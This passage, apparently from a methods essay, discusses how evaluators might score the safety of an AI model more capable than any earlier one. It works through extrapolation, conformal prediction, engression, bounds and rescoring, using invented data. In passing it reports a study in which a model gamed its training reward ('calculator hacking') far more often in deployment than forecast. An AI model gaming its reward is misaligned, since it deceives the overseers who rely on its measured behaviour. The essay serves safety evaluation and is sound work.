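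A backtest assumes that the next step resembles the earlier ones. Recent records have mostly been a few points above the previous best, so errors from those steps don't provide a margin for a 17-point step. Testing longer steps leaves too few models for the fit. In the invented data, predicting the model at 150 from 17 points away would mean fitting the line to the four models from 130 to 133. Even if the relation were straight, the typical error would be about 50 points.

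A step of 10 points is more practical, and the line is then fitted to the 11 models from 130 to 140. If the true relation were the quadratic curve used earlier, this line would be 6.5 points too high at 150. Scatter would typically cause an error of nearly 11 points, enough to hide that difference. At 167, the full line would be 21 points too high.

### Why conformal prediction gives no useful guarantee

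Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin without assuming that they follow a bell curve. If an analyst has 19 past errors and the next is no more likely than any of them to be the largest, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding them all, so the largest past error is a 95% margin. The 17 changes in the capability lead mentioned earlier would give too few errors for a 95% margin, even if every new leader had taken the safety test.

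The argument needs the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A more capable model breaks this condition. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction for new cases that come from a different population. It gives each past error the weight

weight = frequency of that capability in the new population / frequency in the old population

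With weighting, errors from models that resemble the new one count for more. The new model also has a weight, but its error is still unknown and could be any size, so a 95% interval is finite only if the old models hold at least 95% of the total weight. With 20 old models of weight 1 each, the new model's weight can be at most 1.05.

At a capability of 167, the frequency in the old population is zero, so the ratio is infinite. The new model takes all the weight, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. On a test scored from 0 to 100, it covers the whole scale. The guarantee requires that the new population contain nothing that was impossible in the old one, a condition that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states formally.

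Lawal and colleagues tested the methods entirely outside the training range on five data sets. The reweighted method gave no finite interval for 98% of cases. The 11 methods that always gave a finite interval were set to include the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 46% of the time on average. One of them included every true value in a set of ship data under one setting, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of values being predicted. Safety scores may be easier or harder to predict than the values in the concrete and ship data, but the newest models are also outside the range of the earlier data, because no earlier model was as capable.

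### Bounds instead of a single score

The analyst can also state an assumption about the relation beyond 150 and report every expected score that the assumption allows. The table takes the line's value of 82.5 at 150 as exact.

| Assumption beyond 150 | Expected score at 167 | Residual of the model scoring 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected safety does not fall | 82.5 to 100 | −8 to +9.5 |
| It does not fall, and rises by at most 0.5 per index point | 82.5 to 91 | +1 to +9.5 |

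Under the weaker assumption, the model may be safer or less safe than expected. Under the stronger one, it is safer than expected.

The two cases differ only in how steeply safety can rise between 150 and 167. The model is exactly as safe as expected if the average slope there is (92 − 82.5) / 17 = 0.56. It is safer than expected if the slope is lower, and less safe if it is higher. The slope within the data is 1.25, so the model is safer than expected only if the relation flattens to less than half its earlier slope. An analyst can report this break-even slope without choosing a curve.

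These bounds ignore noise. The line's height at 150 has a standard error of 2.5, so the true average there could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 88. The break-even slope could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.87, and the +1 in the table is very uncertain.

The assumption that safety doesn't fall can also be wrong, as it was for sycophancy. If expected safety can fall by any amount beyond 150, the expected score can be anything from 0 to 100.

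### What engression assumes

Engression is the method of Shen and Meinshausen that can extend a curve a little beyond the data when some models are really further along it than their measured capability suggests. Ordinary regression assumes

safety = g(capability) + noise

where g is the curve. Engression assumes

safety = g(capability + noise)

and also that g always rises or always falls. In the second formula, the noise shifts a model along the capability axis.

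Shen and Meinshausen prove that if this shift never exceeds some maximum, engression with unlimited data recovers the curve up to that distance beyond the support. Suppose that all the scatter in the invented data came from such shifts. At a slope of 1.25, a scatter of 6 safety points corresponds to 4.8 capability points, and if the shifts are evenly spread, the largest is 8.3 points. The method could then recover the curve up to about 158, well short of 167.

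The assumption also fits adjusted scores badly. If a developer's safety work adds 5 points to the score that capability alone would have produced, those points are noise of the first kind. Shen and Meinshausen prove that this kind of noise provides no information about how a rising curve continues. In one case they work out, engression produces roughly a straight line when applied to such data. An analyst who made the wrong assumption could therefore get the old line back and mistake it for a new finding.

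The third formula that Cen and colleagues list has noise in both places and is probably the closest to the truth for AI models. Shen and Meinshausen give an example in which extrapolation still works with both kinds of noise, but they don't settle the general case. Sample size is another obstacle. In the quadratic case they analyse, the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving it takes eight times as many models.

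### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one doesn't require a line. Evaluators run both models on the same items, with the same settings and grader, and report the change in safety beside the change in capability. A customer can use this comparison directly when deciding whether to upgrade. Suppose the invented model's predecessor had a capability of 148 and a safety score of 84. The new model is then 8 points safer, give or take about 4 points, and 19 points more capable.

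The comparison removes lasting differences between developers, but it doesn't show whether 8 points is a good result for a capability gain of 19. The result would be better than expected if the slope were 0.3, but worse than expected if it were 0.6.

Predecessors can be a good guide to how a new model will behave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply and counted how often each kind occurred. They compared these forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

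The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour but no better on average. It did better where behaviour changed most, and was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward used in training, which it predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. OpenAI has nevertheless started to use the method in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

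Even a comparison between two versions of the same model can go wrong if the grader is unreliable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave four small models further training on harmless tasks and compared each with its original version. Whether safety appeared to change depended on the benchmark and the grader. Some models had learned to answer with a single letter or word and did so even when asked for harmful help. An automatic grader marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

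Smaller models released alongside the new one are another possible comparison, since they probably share much of its safety training. But a developer rarely releases more than a few, and a trend line through them still has to be extrapolated to the larger new model. Chen and colleagues also found that a data set's effects on weaker models were a poorer basis for forecasts than their own method, which relied mainly on analyzing the data set itself.

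### Rescoring the model later

Evaluators can wait to report an adjusted score until there are models both less and more capable than the new one. They keep the new model's original result, give the same safety test to later models, and fit a new line through the results of those with similar capability. If the highest score on the capability index keeps rising by 14 points a year, models 5 points ahead of the current leader will exist in about four months.

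Suppose five later models have these results:

| Capability | 163 | 165 | 168 | 170 | 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 84 | 88 | 85 | 90 | 87 |

A line through them gives an expected score of 86.6 at 167, so the new model's residual is +5.4 instead of −11.75. With the usual scatter of 6 points, the residual's standard error is 6.6. That is still large, but the result no longer depends on the shape of a curve across a gap in the data. The rescoring also shows that the old line was about 17 points too high at 167, an error evaluators can use in later backtests.

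Rescoring assumes that later models are a fair standard for the new model. If safety training has improved, the later models will be safer at the same capability. If the improvement is 10.5 points a year, as assumed in an earlier example, and the later models come out six months later on average, they have an advantage of 5.25 points. The new model's residual would be about +10.7 compared with models of its own time. Rescoring also comes months too late to inform the decision to release the model, and the developer may have withdrawn or changed it by then.

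### Using an absolute threshold

Evaluators can ask whether the new model is safe enough for a particular use, without comparing it with other models. They choose the required score before testing and check whether the whole confidence interval lies above it. The invented model's score of 92% on 500 items has a 95% interval of 89.6% to 94.4%, so the model clearly passes a threshold of 85% but hasn't been shown to pass one of 90%. If it kept scoring 92%, a test of about 710 items would be enough to show that it passes the 90% threshold.

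Stricter thresholds take many more trials to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Using a threshold assumes that the test reflects the intended use, and that assumption can be wrong. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations are built from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as often as chance would, while the simulated conversations predicted it in 12. Passing a deliberately difficult test may therefore be weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

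The right threshold can also depend on capability. A model that can do more damage each time it fails should fail less often, but how much less often is a judgement about harm that can't be made by regression.

### Does withholding a score leave the strongest models unjudged?

If evaluators publish adjusted scores only for models within the capability range of the existing data, the most capable models will have no adjusted score when people are deciding whether to use them. A developer could also avoid a bad score by setting a capability record. The critics' objection is reasonable, because evaluators can still use a rough adjusted score to warn people about a very unsafe model.

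Even without the adjusted score, a report can still include the raw score, the threshold and the comparison with the predecessor. Bounds can also identify a very unsafe model, even one with record capability, if we assume that expected safety doesn't fall beyond a capability of 150. Under that assumption, a model at 167 with a safety score of 70 is at least 12.5 points below expectation, whatever the shape of the curve. Allowing for noise in the line and the test, any score below about 76 would justify the same conclusion.

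A developer could still avoid a mildly negative score. That seems to matter little, since this far beyond the data such a score may only reflect the choice of curve.

Reporting nothing is also risky, because readers may extend the line themselves. Lawal and colleagues recommend treating a method's failure to give an interval as a result. Evaluators could likewise list the models that have no adjusted score, along with the reason and the range of scores that remain possible.

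### A report on the invented model

The results that need no extrapolation come first. The threshold of 90% is one that the evaluators chose before the test.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety score | 92% of 500 items; 95% interval 89.6% to 94.4% |
| Threshold of 90% | Not yet established; about 200 more items could settle it |
| Change from the predecessor | 8 points safer (±4) and 19 points more capable |
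| Comparison group | 21 models with capabilities from 130 to 150 |
| Distance from the support | 17 points, or 85% of its width; no close neighbours |
| Expected score | 82.5 to 100 before noise, if safety does not fall beyond 150 |
| Capability-adjusted safety score | Withheld; −8 to +9.5 before noise |
| Break-even slope from 150 to 167 | 0.56 per index point, or 0.25 to 0.87 allowing for error in the line; the slope within the data is 1.25 |
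| Backtest | None for a step of this size |
| Rescoring | When five models within 5 points, at least two of them more capable, have taken the same test |

The table omits the straight line's −11.75, which relies on an expected score above the test's maximum.
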